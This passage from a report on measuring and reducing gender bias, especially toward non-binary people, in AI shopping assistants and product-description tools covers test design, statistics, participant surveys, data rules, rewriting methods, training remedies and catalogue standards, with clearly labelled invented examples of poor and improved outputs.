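| "Mr Reed will collect their parcel." | Correct | Correct | Right pronoun, wrong title |

The third note is polite, so counting it as an error is too strict, but counting it as correct could hide a pattern if the assistant uses "his" and "her" for other customers and avoids pronouns only for people like Sam. It is best to put outputs without pronouns in their own category and compare how often they occur in each arm.

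Subramonian and colleagues point out that whether a gendered word is wrong depends on the person and the context. Some people who use "they" are happy with "Mr". A program can search thousands of outputs for titles and words such as "girl", but somebody should read a sample from every arm, including outputs the program didn't flag.

### What more arms cost

The t-shirt listing has six arms once the "unisex" title appears in both departments: women's, men's, unisex title in women's, unisex title in men's, unisex in all fields, and blank. The number of possible pairs for n arms is

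$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

so two arms make one pair and six make 15. With 50 products and 250 outputs for each arm, as in the eBay study, the total rises from 25,000 outputs to 75,000. One baseline edit adds another 12,500.

False alarms are a bigger problem than the number of outputs. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, a comparison with no real difference still has a 5% chance of looking significant. A six-arm test has 15 pairs to compare. If those comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 54%. They aren't independent, because the pairs share arms, but the risk is still high. It also grows with every extra measure. Seven measures on 15 pairs make 105 tests, and about five of those would look significant by luck.

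Yang and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 15 tests, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.0033. This limits false alarms but makes real differences harder to detect, so running fewer tests is better.

Most of the 15 pairs don't answer a real question, so before generating anything, the tester can write down the ones that do. For the t-shirt listing, the comparisons described earlier come to six, counting the blank version against each department and the unisex title against the plain title in each department.

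Six contrasts on one main measure give a threshold of 0.0083. The plan should also name that measure, such as the share of descriptions with a phrase like "for men and women". The tester can still look at the other nine pairs, but should report anything found there as a lead to check with new outputs.

Spreading the same number of outputs over more products usually also helps. Descriptions of one t-shirt resemble each other, so 250 of them contain much less information about the catalogue than 250 descriptions of different items. With 75,000 outputs, counting phrases would work better on 500 products with 25 outputs per arm than on 50 products with 250. However, if the tester trains the classifier separately for each product, it needs a few hundred examples of each.

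### Report each group separately

An average over all customers can hide very bad results for a small group. Suppose an assistant uses the right pronoun 99% of the time for most customers but only 40% of the time for those who use "they". If 0.14% of customers use "they", the same as the non-binary share in the Canadian census, the overall accuracy is 98.9%. Raising the 40% to 100% would increase overall accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

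Giving every pronoun group the same weight also distorts the results. In GIFI's recognition test, the eight neopronouns make up eight elevenths of the average accuracy and "they" makes up one eleventh, although far more non-binary people use "they" than neopronouns. A model could greatly improve its average by learning "thon" and "co" while getting worse for most non-binary users.

Neither set of weights is right for every purpose, so the report should start with a row for each arm, giving the number of outputs, the rate of each kind of error and a margin of uncertainty. An average can follow, with its weights stated. The same table should include the baseline result so that readers can see whether a gap of three points is larger than the effect of rewording.

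### When equal outputs are the wrong target

Yang and colleagues' method measures whether a model is sensitive to gender, but they say it doesn't show whether that sensitivity is appropriate. In their medical tests, they removed the cases in which gender should affect the answer. A shop can't always do that, because some outputs should differ between customers. For example, the right pronoun in Sam's parcel note depends on Sam, and an assistant that wrote "his" for everyone would treat customers the same but often get the pronoun wrong.

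Equality is also too weak a target for some errors. As the eBay study showed, a phrase such as "for men and women" can appear equally often in every arm and still leave people out in all of them. The tester therefore has to choose a target for each measure:

| What the tester measures | Target |
| --- | --- |
| Price and quality of the t-shirts suggested for the same request | The same for every shopper, within the variation from a baseline edit |
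| Pronouns in the parcel note | The ones that the shopper gave, with equal accuracy for each group |
| Departments searched | The ones that the shopper asked for |
| "For men and women" in a description of a unisex shirt | None in any arm |
| Chest measurement and cut | Whatever is true of the shirt |

The first row is harder to apply than it looks. If a woman, a man and a non-binary shopper all ask for a plain navy t-shirt and mention nothing else, the assistant might reasonably show the woman women's sizes and the man men's sizes. It has no equivalent default for the non-binary shopper, so it may have to show both or ask about fit. Either response would differ from the other two and lower the assistant's similarity score, though the shopper may well prefer it to a guess.

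## Testing with non-binary participants

Only non-binary shoppers can tell a tester whether they would rather see both sets of sizes or answer a question about fit. The tests described so far use text that a tester wrote or copied. They can show whether an assistant used the right pronoun or searched both departments, but not whether people found a shirt they liked, felt excluded by its description, or trusted the assistant enough to mention their gender.

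Trust matters because a prompt that includes "I'm non-binary" represents only the users who would say so. *I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about asking chatbots for health and relationship advice. Several were reluctant to tell a chatbot that they were LGBTQ+, and one feared that it might be connected to a government effort to track transgender people. Only a third of the 21 transgender participants felt positive about chatbots, compared with 72.5% of the other LGBTQ+ participants. The Advocate reported that non-binary people had the most negative views of AI in a 2025 national US survey. Many non-binary people could therefore avoid a system even if it passed every swap test.

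### Who judged the eBay descriptions

The human judges in Kelly and colleagues' eBay study were 20 annotators, of whom 12 described themselves as women and 8 as men, and four expert reviewers, three women and one man. The paper lists only the answers that people chose, so the question may have offered others. All 20 annotators described themselves as white, and the researchers acknowledge that this limited the range of perspectives.

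If 1% of people are non-binary, a random group of 24 raters has a 79% chance of including none. Testers who want non-binary raters therefore have to recruit them specifically, rather than just avoid excluding them.

The reviewers still noticed that "men and women" leaves people out, so spotting such a phrase doesn't require a non-binary rater. But the study can't show how much the phrase bothers non-binary shoppers, or whether something else, which none of the 24 noticed, bothers them more.

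### What 25 people thought of ChatGPT's stories

For *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), Gaba, Wall and colleagues interviewed eight men, eight women and nine people in a combined "non-binary/transgender" group, for an average of 65 minutes each. Participants read stories that ChatGPT had written from four prompts, such as "Tell me a story about a person buying a car". The researchers also wrote versions of each prompt with "man", "woman" and "non-binary person" in place of "person", and ran each of the 16 prompts ten times.

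The stories about non-binary people were often about being non-binary. Being misgendered was one of the characters' most common problems, and one story compared a car's versatility to its buyer's "fluid identity". When the prompt said only "person", ChatGPT used "she" in 22 of the 40 stories, "he" in 15 and no pronoun in 3.

Participants in the non-binary/transgender group called the non-binary stories condescending, stereotypical and "cis-centric" (written from the viewpoint of people who aren't transgender). One objected that the stories reduced a non-binary person to a struggle. Someone relying on word counts could easily have missed this problem. "Resilience", for example, appeared less often in the non-binary stories (21 times) than in the stories about women (27 times).

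One member of the non-binary/transgender group was "definitely offended" by the non-binary stories, while another found them inauthentic but not necessarily offensive. The group also split over the "person" stories, which some liked for making fewer assumptions about gender and others disliked for leaving non-binary people out. Two men saw nothing wrong with the non-binary stories. Most of the women weren't offended by them, though some felt unqualified to judge. Averaging the responses of all 25 people would therefore have hidden how unacceptable the stories seemed to many of the people they were supposed to represent.

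The prompts may explain part of the result. People rarely mention that a car buyer is non-binary unless it matters to the story, so a model could reasonably take the word as a request to write about gender. That doesn't excuse a condescending story, but it means the result may not carry over to a customer who mentions being non-binary and then asks for a t-shirt.

The study is also limited because its stories came from the free version of ChatGPT 3.5 in February 2024, and participants could only read them, not reply. The combined group may have included transgender men and women, so its views aren't necessarily those of non-binary people. Gaba and colleagues report statistically significant differences in trust, with men trusting ChatGPT most, but eight or nine people per group is too few to draw strong conclusions about men or non-binary people in general.

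Gross (2023) had already found the basic pattern without participants. In *What ChatGPT Tells Us about Gender*, Gross asked ChatGPT for the typical traits of a non-binary person and received a list entirely about gender. The interviews added people's reactions and problems from their own use of ChatGPT. One participant with an androgynous name said ChatGPT kept replacing it with women's names.

### QueerAF's 94%

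*Revealed* (Parsons, 2026) describes how QueerAF, a British LGBTQ+ news organisation, and the researcher Chloe Turner surveyed QueerAF's readers. They used the readers' concerns and suggested prompts to put 168 questions about trans people to Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Of the 504 answers, 94% contained at least one legal or medical term. When asked why some people are transgender, all three models referred to a mix of biological and other factors.

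Turner argues that such answers can be accurate in a narrow sense and still treat trans people's lives as a matter for doctors and courts, with little room for what trans people know about themselves. The criticism is reasonable, and fact-checking the answers wouldn't have led to it.

The 94% is weaker evidence because some of the questions were about healthcare and policy, which a chatbot can hardly discuss without a medical or legal term. One such term in a long answer also doesn't make the whole answer medical or legal. It would be more informative to count only the questions about history and personal experience, and compare that rate with the rate for similar questions about another group. The investigation was also about trans people in general, so it can't show how the models describe non-binary people.

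### Benchmarks built from community surveys

A survey can also supply the inputs for an automatic test. To build the *WinoQueer* benchmark, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) asked 295 LGBTQ+ people which stereotypes had harmed them. About a quarter described themselves as non-binary. The researchers turned the answers into 45,540 pairs of sentences. In each pair, one sentence applies a stereotype to an LGBTQ+ identity and the other applies it to a straight or cisgender (not transgender) one.

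The score is the percentage of pairs in which a model assigns the first sentence a higher probability. A score of 50 means no overall preference. Across 20 models, the average was 66.5 for all identities and 70.8 for the sentences about non-binary people. The models were all small and are now old.

A high score is evidence that a model has absorbed the stereotypes, but Felkner and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't rule this out. The benchmark uses a small set of sentence templates and only the pronouns "he", "she" and "they". The respondents were English-speaking adults who were mostly American and skewed young.

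Stereotypes also vary by language and country, so other researchers have repeated the survey elsewhere. *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (2026) collected 430 experiences of bias in German-speaking settings from 103 people. One of the most frequent was being told they were confused or going through a phase (27 mentions).

A community can also list harms without writing test sentences. For *Queering the Audits*, Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026) ran a 90-minute workshop where 16 queer people with technical backgrounds in AI examined four kinds of system. They sorted the harms into four types: content (what a system produces), conduct (what behaviour it enables), contact (whom it connects or separates) and contract (the terms on which people use it). Participants worried that the company behind a free chatbot with personalised ads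 would use what people said about their identity to target them. A shopping assistant could use "I'm non-binary" in the same way, even though its replies might look fine.

Pranav and colleagues present the workshop as a proof of concept. They didn't compare it with a technical audit of the same systems, so they can't say whether it found anything an audit would have missed. They also didn't collect demographic details, so nobody knows how many participants were non-binary. *Amplifying Trans and Nonbinary Voices*, a 2025 taxonomy of language-model harms by Ungless and colleagues, may be a more specific starting point.

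WinoQueer's method is more useful for the t-shirt test than its sentences, since product descriptions are unlikely to include claims that someone is sinful. A shop could ask non-binary customers which descriptions or questions have put them off buying something, and turn the answers into test inputs.

### How many participants a test needs

Suppose a tester wants to know whether non-binary shoppers have a problem with the shopping assistant more often than other shoppers do. If the true rates are 14% and 10%, the number of people needed in each group is

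$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,0.14 \times 0.86 + 0.10 \times 0.90\,]}{(0.14 - 0.10)^2} \approx 1{,}030$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 1% of users are non-binary, a random sample would need about 103,000 people to include 1,030 of them. At the Canadian census figure of 0.14%, it would need about 736,000.

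These figures assume the tester compares two groups of equal size. Most people in a random sample aren't non-binary, and using all of their answers makes the 10% figure very precise. The test then needs only about 600 non-binary people, or a random sample of 60,000, which is still far more than most companies would pay for.

Larger differences are much easier to detect. If the rates were 30% and 10%, about 60 people in each group would be enough. A small study can therefore find a serious problem, but a result of "no significant difference" with 60 people per group does not rule out the smaller gap of 14% against 10%.

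In a random sample, false answers can also make up a large share of a rare group. If 1% of a sample of 10,000 are non-binary, that is about 100 people. If 1% of the other 9,900 tick "non-binary" by mistake or as a joke, they add another 99, and about half of the people recorded as non-binary are misclassified.

### Ways round the sample problem

| Approach | What the tester gains | What the tester gives up |
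| --- | --- | --- |
| Targeted recruitment | Enough non-binary participants at a realistic cost | A sample that represents all non-binary users |
| Repeated tasks | More answers from each participant | Variety, because one person's answers resemble each other |
| Interviews | Reasons, and problems that nobody thought to test for | Reliable rates |
| Pooled studies | A large group built from several small ones | Control over the task and the questions |
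| Merging small groups into "other" | A larger group on paper | Any difference within the group |

Targeted recruitment is usually the place to start, but it takes effort. Gaba and colleagues couldn't find enough non-binary people through university emails, Slack and X, and recruited three through a commercial website. Hobbs and colleagues used Prolific, a site that finds paid survey participants, and aimed for at least 20% transgender respondents. They missed that target in the first round, so they refined their filters. Of 100 completed surveys, they discarded 21 for signs of bots or poor quality and another 6 that weren't mainly in English. The final 73 participants included 15 non-binary people.

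People who distrust AI companies may also refuse to take part in their research. *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (2026) cites interviews in which trans and non-binary users of voice assistants said they deeply distrusted AI developers and were uncomfortable being visible to them. A company that tests only with volunteers may therefore overestimate how much non-binary users trust it.

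With repeated tasks, each participant might judge 20 product descriptions. Because one person's answers tend to resemble each other, they count for less than answers from 20 people. For n people who give m answers each, with a correlation of ρ between one person's answers, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If each person gives 20 answers and the correlation between answers from the same person is 0.1, about 150 people provide as much information as 1,030 people who answer once. If the correlation is 0.3, it takes about 345 people. Collecting several answers per person works for judging descriptions, but not for questions such as "Would you use this shop again?", which each person can answer only once.

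Interviews are good for finding problems, but they give only a rough estimate of how common those problems are. If a problem affects a quarter of non-binary users, nine randomly chosen interviewees will include at least one affected person about 92% of the time. But if three of the nine report it, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 70%.

Seven companies with 150 non-binary participants each could reach the 1,030 by pooling their data, provided they agree on the task and the gender question beforehand. Existing studies are hard to combine. For example, Gaba and colleagues put non-binary and transgender people in one group, while Hobbs and colleagues asked about the two separately. The systems also change, so answers about a 2024 chatbot may not belong in the same average as answers about a 2026 one.

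Merging groups is the easiest option and usually the worst, because it can hide differences between them. In WinoQueer, BERT-large (the version that ignores capital letters) scored 73 on stereotypes about transgender people and 34 on stereotypes about non-binary people, where 50 is neutral. The average of the two is 53.5, which looks almost unbiased. When groups are too small to analyse separately, it is better to describe the individual answers, without identifying anyone, than to calculate a rate for "other".

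A shop could reasonably start with about ten interviews, write tasks based on what it learns, and then recruit 150 non-binary people to do 20 tasks each.

### How to ask about gender

The survey in *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026) asks "What is your gender?" and offers "Female", "Male" and "Other". A non-binary person can answer only "Other", and so might someone who objects to the question, which leaves the researchers unable to tell them apart. A better version for the t-shirt test would be "How do you describe your gender? Select all that apply", with these options:

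- Woman
- Man
- Non-binary
- I use another term: ____
- Prefer not to say

Allowing several answers to the gender question matters because some people are, for example, both non-binary and a woman. In the survey by Hobbs and colleagues, 73 people selected 82 answers, including two write-ins ("Questioning" and "Gender queer"). Before looking at the results, the tester has to decide how to count people who choose more than one answer. Counting them in every group they chose is simple and respects their answers, but the groups then overlap, so a standard comparison between them no longer works. For a test focused on non-binary users, it may be easier to compare everyone who selected "non-binary" with everyone who didn't.

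"Transgender" shouldn't be on this list, because a transgender person can also be a woman or a man. If the tester needs to know whether a participant is transgender, a separate yes-or-no question works better.

People who decline to give their gender should stay in the results as their own category. Guessing their gender from a name would defeat the purpose of asking. It also helps to tell participants beforehand why they are being asked, who will see their answer and when the company will delete it, and to keep the answer out of their shopping account.

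A separate question about sex is needed only where sex affects the result, and a more specific question is often better. A shop checking whether a shirt will fit can ask for a chest measurement. A hospital testing a triage model may need to know whether a patient can be pregnant.

### Sex data and gender data

Two official reviews disagree about whether to ask about sex or gender first. *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022), from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, recommends collecting gender by default, and sex only where biological traits matter, such as in cancer screening. Gender is usually more relevant to how people live and how others treat them, and questions about someone's body can be intrusive. However, the report's gender question would need adapting for a test with non-binary users. It lists female, male, transgender and,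 for Indigenous respondents, "Two-Spirit", but non-binary people have to write in their own term, and everyone is limited to one answer.

The UK government commissioned the other review from the sociologist Alice Sullivan. Her 2025 report recommends recording biological sex by default, and asking about gender identity separately when there is a reason to. Sex strongly predicts many outcomes in health, crime and employment, and researchers can't track those differences if the meaning of the question changes between surveys. When one sex is rare in the data, as women are among people convicted of violent crimes, classifying a few people differently can also shift the figures.

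Both reviews oppose a single question that mixes sex and gender. The Boston hospital records described earlier have this problem because they used one "gender" field for both. For the t-shirt test, the National Academies' default makes more sense, because the tester wants to know how the system treats people who identify in different ways. Sullivan's argument is stronger for a medical system, although even there, a patient's sex at birth isn't enough to establish which organs they have now.

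### Rules on collecting the data

In the United States, an executive order of January 20, 2025 defines sex as male or female and directs federal agencies not to ask for gender identity on forms that ask for sex. Agencies then removed the more than 360 survey questions mentioned earlier. The order governs federal agencies, so it doesn't stop a company from asking its own test participants about gender. But it makes good national figures harder to find, and without them a company can't easily check whether its non-binary participants resemble the country's non-binary population.

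EU data protection law (the GDPR) restricts the use of particularly sensitive personal data, including information about health, sex life and sexual orientation. The GDPR doesn't list gender identity, but a participant's answer about it can reveal information that it does list, so it is safer to treat the answer as sensitive. A company can still collect such data with the participant's explicit consent.

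The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds an exception for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Their providers may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only if they can't do so with other data, including synthetic data. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. A tool that writes t-shirt descriptions wouldn't normally count as high-risk, so its maker couldn't rely on this exception. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to other AI systems. A company that wants to use existing customer data without asking for consent should check whether that change applies yet.

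## Generating text that does not assume two genders

An instruction such as "be inclusive" is hard to test, because two people can read the same description and disagree about whether it complies. Five narrower rules deal with most of the problems described so far, and anyone who has both the input and the output can check them:

1. Don't give a person a gender that the input doesn't give.
2. Name a product's department once, where it helps the buyer.
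3. Describe the cut and measurements instead of the wearer.
4. Replace "men and women" with "everyone" or "anyone", or leave it out.
5. Use the pronouns that a person states, including "he" and "she".

### A listing, rewritten

Suppose a seller lists a women's navy t-shirt in size M. The listing gives the material, the cut and two measurements. A model might write this (an invented example):

> Made for women who love effortless style, this women's navy t-shirt has a flattering fit that every woman will adore. Ideal for busy moms running errands, it also makes a great gift for her.

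The same shirt under the five rules:

> This plain navy cotton t-shirt is a women's size M with a fitted waist and short sleeves. It measures 96 cm around the chest and 62 cm from shoulder to hem.

| Before | After | Reason for the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five gendered words | "Women's size M" | The department tells the buyer which sizing applies, and once is enough |
| "Flattering fit" | "Fitted waist" and two measurements | Buyers can compare the numbers with a shirt they own |
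| "Busy moms running errands" | Nothing | The listing has no information about the buyer's children or plans |
| "A great gift for her" | Nothing | Nobody mentioned a gift, or a woman |

If the seller hasn't supplied measurements, the model has to leave them out. An invented chest measurement is worse than the word "flattering", because someone may buy the shirt based on that measurement.

### An assistant's reply, rewritten

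Suppose Sam Reed, the they/them shopper from the earlier tests, asks for the navy work t-shirt and the parcel note in one message. A bad reply might be:

> As a non-binary person, you deserve clothes that celebrate who you are! This gender-free tee lets you express your authentic self at work. Your note: "Mr Reed will collect his parcel after work."

A better one:

> Here are two plain navy t-shirts. One has a straight cut and a 104 cm chest ($18), and the other has a fitted waist and a 96 cm chest ($22). Which is closer to a shirt that fits you well? Here is your note: "Sam Reed will collect their parcel after work."

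The bad reply treats Sam as non-binary, but not everyone who uses "they" is. It then includes two sentences based on that assumption and gives no price or size. The note adds a title that Sam didn't use and uses the wrong pronoun.

The better reply uses Sam's pronouns in the note and otherwise just answers the question. It includes shirts from both departments and asks about fit, so Sam doesn't have to pick a gender to see any. Once Sam chooses a shirt, the assistant should name its department so that Sam can pick the right size.

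### When the model starts from a photo

eBay's newer listing tool starts from photos, so the model may see someone wearing the shirt and guess that person's gender. Villalba-Osés, Muñoz-García and Consuegra-Ayala (2025), in *Revealing Gender Bias in Language Models through Fashion Image Captioning*, tested such guesses in Spanish. They took 25 photos from the "men" category of a fashion dataset and 25 from "women", and had three AI systems caption each photo twice.

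Researchers asked GPT-4o and Grok to describe "the person". Copilot consistently avoided gender with that wording, so they asked it about "the man or woman" instead.

| System | Gender matched the dataset | Gender didn't match | No gender given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| Copilot | 44% | 6% | 50% |
| Grok | 90% | 0% | 10% |

The study counts a match as a correct answer, which makes sense for a system designed to label gender but not for a description tool. The prompt gave no gender, and nobody had asked the people in the photos for theirs. Judged as description tools, GPT-4o and Grok each broke the first rule on 90% of the photos.

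GPT-4o left out gender for only two of the 43 people whose appearance fitted the stereotype for their category, but for three of the four whose appearance went against it. Grok also left out gender for three of those four. Four photos are too few to establish a pattern, but a model that leaves out gender only for people who go against the stereotype is still sorting everyone by appearance.

A tester who repeats this with t-shirt photos needs a baseline edit for images, because *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) found that shifting a picture's colours or masking an object can change a model's measured gender bias. The simplest fix for a shop is to ask for a description of the garment without mentioning the person.

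### Prompts, filters and rewriting models

Changing the prompt is the cheapest method. Wording can matter a lot, since "the man or woman" was enough to get gendered captions for half the photos in the Copilot result. A company should therefore check whether its prompt template mentions two genders before it adds instructions. Worked examples can also help, as they did when Tang and colleagues tested neopronouns. No published test appears to have measured the effect of rules like these five on product descriptions, so a shop would have to generate descriptions with and without the rules and count the difference.

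A phrase filter works from a list, like the eBay phrase counts, but replaces or rejects the phrases it finds. It misses the same wording as the counts, and it can also damage text that was fine. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that swaps gendered words. The program needed rules for the surrounding words because "her" sometimes corresponds to "him" and sometimes to "his". It also had to skip quotations and web addresses. A shop's filter would need similar exceptions, for example to avoid changing the book title *Little Women*.

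A second language model can handle more varied wording by rewriting the whole description. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) used a Llama model to turn gendered sentences into neutral ones. The best prompt was right on 96 of 100 sentences, and most of its errors were small cases of neutralising too much. That figure is probably a little high, because the prompt was chosen by its score on those same sentences. The sentences were also short, averaging about 12 tokens. When Kotek and colleagues asked models to rewrite longer texts for other purposes, the models often added a gender, so the rewritten description needs checking as well.

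You and colleagues also tried to control gender inside the model. They looked for artificial neurons that respond mainly to feminine, masculine or neutral sentences, then switched off the sets for the two unwanted forms while the model rewrote a sentence. Most of these neurons were in the first few layers. They report more precise control than with two earlier methods, but the technique requires access to the model's internals, so a shop that rents a closed model can't use it.

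For most shops, a better prompt plus a short filter is a sensible start. A rewriting model adds cost and can introduce new errors, so it's worth adding only if the prompt and filter leave a lot of problems.

### Training, and why it can make things worse

Demir and colleagues, most of them at Meta, studied what they call counterfactual invariance, which means that changing a prompt detail irrelevant to the task shouldn't change the substance or tone of the answer. For example, a man and a woman should get equally good cooking instructions.

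They began with a small Qwen model and fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts from conversations that didn't mention people. The fine-tuned model was even-handed but not very helpful. They then applied standard reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, a reward model (a program trained to predict which answers people prefer) scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. The answers improved overall, but the quality gaps between groups widened.

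The reward model was partly responsible. When the researchers gave it identical answers under a male and a female version of the prompt, it scored the male version higher 73.8% of the time. A constant preference for male prompts would not affect training, which only compares answers to the same prompt. But the preference varied with the answer. The male prompt's advantage was 0.38 points for answers written for that prompt and only 0.09 for answers written for the female one. Half the difference, about 0.15 points, is a bonus for matching an answer to the gender in the prompt, so training teaches the model to match its answers to that gender.

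The most successful of their four remedies compares the two sets of answers under the same prompt. Let x and x′ be the female and male prompts, y and y′ the model's answers to them, r the reward score, and τ the program that swaps gendered words. Training then also tries to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2$$

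The first half compares the average score of the answers the woman got with the average score the man's answers would get if they were reworded for a woman. The second half makes the same comparison with the roles reversed.

This version received the best ratings for open-ended answers and was about as helpful as the standard one. Still, all four remedies only slowed the growth of bias. When the researchers mixed in prompts where gender matters, the gap on one benchmark of yes-or-no decisions was as wide as with no remedy.

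The standard model also looked unbiased on BBQ, a multiple-choice bias test, but it scored worst on every rating of its written answers. A shop that buys a model based on its multiple-choice scores could easily miss the problem.

None of this tested non-binary people, since every gender pair was female and male. Extending the method would take a third prompt and neutral forms in the swapping program, which currently has none and turns "men and women" into "women and men". Adding "they" would be awkward because the word often refers to several people, so a simple program couldn't always tell which uses to change back.

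### Four ways to overcorrect

| Failure | Example | How it shows in a test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoiding pronouns altogether | "Sam Reed will collect Sam Reed's parcel" | More outputs without pronouns, or more repeated names, for "they" than for "he" and "she" |
| Using "they" for someone who stated "he" or "she" | A customer who gave "she/her" gets "their parcel" | Errors in the "he" and "she" arms, which a test of only "they" would miss |
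| Making identity the subject | A paragraph on self-expression in reply to a t-shirt request | Words such as "identity" in the "I'm non-binary" arm but not in the "I'm a woman" arm |
| Removing facts a buyer needs | "Shoes, size 9" | Facts in the listing that are missing from the description |

Using "they" for everyone overrides the choice of people who have stated other pronouns. A transgender woman who gives her pronouns as "she/her" and is called "they" could reasonably conclude that the assistant doesn't accept her as a woman.

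The identity problem affects men and women too. In a sample from one of Demir and colleagues' trained models, the answer to a question about a female change management executive's role described a job centred on gender inclusion, while the answer for a male executive was mostly about strategy and managing staff. Even with the best remedy, most remaining failures were unrequested comments or disclaimers about identity.

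To score this, the researchers instructed three language models to lower an answer's score if it contained inclusive language that it wouldn't have contained had the prompt been about the other gender. A tester can use the same comparison for non-binary customers. The three models' scores agreed only moderately after correcting for chance, so a person should read a sample of the answers.

A list of required facts makes it easy to check whether the text has left any out. In US sizes, a men's 9 is a bigger shoe than a women's 9, so "size 9" alone will lead to returns. A filter that deletes every "men's" and "women's" would pass a test for gendered words, but it would make the shop worse for everyone, including non-binary buyers, who also need to know which sizing a shoe uses.

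### Languages with grammatical gender

English marks a person's gender mostly in pronouns and a few nouns. In Spanish and German, many more words for people have masculine and feminine forms. A Spanish shop that greets a customer has to choose between "bienvenido" for a man and "bienvenida" for a woman, unless it uses a neutral phrase such as "Te damos la bienvenida" ("we welcome you"). A German shop has to choose between "Kunde" (masculine) and "Kundin" (feminine) for a single customer, because the neutral "Kundschaft" only works for customers as a group.

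Describing the garment also helps here, because the adjective agrees with the garment. A "camiseta cómoda" (comfortable t-shirt) is feminine whoever wears it. Filters that search for gendered pronouns transfer badly, though. In German, "sie" can mean "she" or "they", and "Sie" is the polite "you", so they would flag many harmless sentences.

Polish is harder still, since even "I bought" has a masculine form ("kupiłem") and a feminine one ("kupiłam"). *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025) describes a set of human-written Polish examples of inclusive proofreading and translation. Models trained on them only partly learned to write inclusive Polish. The researchers expect a larger set of good examples to help.

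A translation tool can also ask users what they meant. *The past and future of Fairslator* (Měchura, 2026) describes one that finds ambiguous words in an English text, asks the user about them, and rewrites the German, French, Czech or Irish translation to match the answers. This suits a seller checking one listing but is less practical for a shop translating a million listings overnight.

### Does neutral wording take a side?

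Some people object that neutral wording is a political statement because it presents a disputed view of gender as the default. Whether the objection holds depends on the wording rule. "Fitted waist, 96 cm chest" is true of the shirt whatever the reader believes about gender, and "for anyone who collects toy cars" still includes all the boys and girls who collect them. A shopper who thinks there are only two genders loses nothing from either wording.

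The rule about stated pronouns is different because neither following it nor breaking it is neutral. An assistant that writes "their parcel" for Sam is accepting Sam's choice of pronoun, and some people think it shouldn't. An assistant that writes "his" is overruling Sam. A company can defend using the stated pronoun as ordinary courtesy to a customer.

Gender-neutral text can also read badly. "The wearer will find that the wearer's arms move freely" is worse than the gendered sentence it replaces. Addressing the reader as "you" or leaving the person out of the sentence usually fixes this. Singular "they" is less of a problem than it may seem, because few English speakers would stumble over "somebody left their umbrella". A shop can test its own listings by showing customers the gendered and neutral versions, without explaining the difference, and asking which they prefer.

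### The US order on "woke AI"

The objection has become part of US purchasing policy. In July 2025, *Executive Order 14319* (Trump, 2025) told federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order lists "transgenderism" among the concepts it objects to, and one of its examples is a model that told a user not to misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

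The order applies to federal purchases, so it doesn't restrict the AI tools that eBay offers sellers. It also makes an exception for judgements that the user prompts.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. This guidance doesn't mention gender or pronouns, and it lapses in December 2027 unless the White House budget office extends it. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

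The contract terms have since become milder. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, made a new AI clause mandatory from October 19, 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency removed a ban on building in ideological judgements and most references to "unbiased AI principles". Vendors must instead make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity.

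However, the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that she doesn't know exactly what that phrase means. The Pentagon has also kept the original principles. Its October 20 memo calls compliance mandatory and supplies template contract language, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

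These terms probably allow "their parcel" in a note for Sam, who asked for that pronoun. An unrequested paragraph about gender identity is more likely to breach them, but the five rules would already remove it. No agency appears to have explained how it would treat pronouns, so a developer that sells the same model to agencies and shops may be more cautious than the terms require.

Developers also publish their own guidelines. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. Since an update in October 2026, the Spec has been based on faithfulness to what people intend, and their instructions are ordinarily the clearest evidence of that intent. Under this principle, a model should use the pronouns a customer states. The principle gives much less guidance when a customer hasn't stated any, so a shop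 still needs its own rule against guessing.

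## Categorising products and customers without forcing two genders

A description tool can write "fitted waist, 96 cm chest" only if the catalogue contains those facts. When a listing contains little more than "Women" and "M", the model must rely mostly on the department. A shop can add better fields to its own catalogue, but it also sends its listings to search engines and shopping assistants, which have their own rules about gender.

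### What catalogue standards accept

Google has the strictest rules of the systems compared here. Shops must label each piece of clothing or accessory in its free listings "male", "female" or "unisex", apart from a few items such as shoelaces and keychains. The same rule covers Shopping ads in six countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. According to Google's *How to fix*, clothing needs a gender value to appear, and a missing value can lower a product's performance in search. A blank doesn't count as "unisex", since Google's *Enum Gender*, a page for programmers, lists "unspecified" separately.

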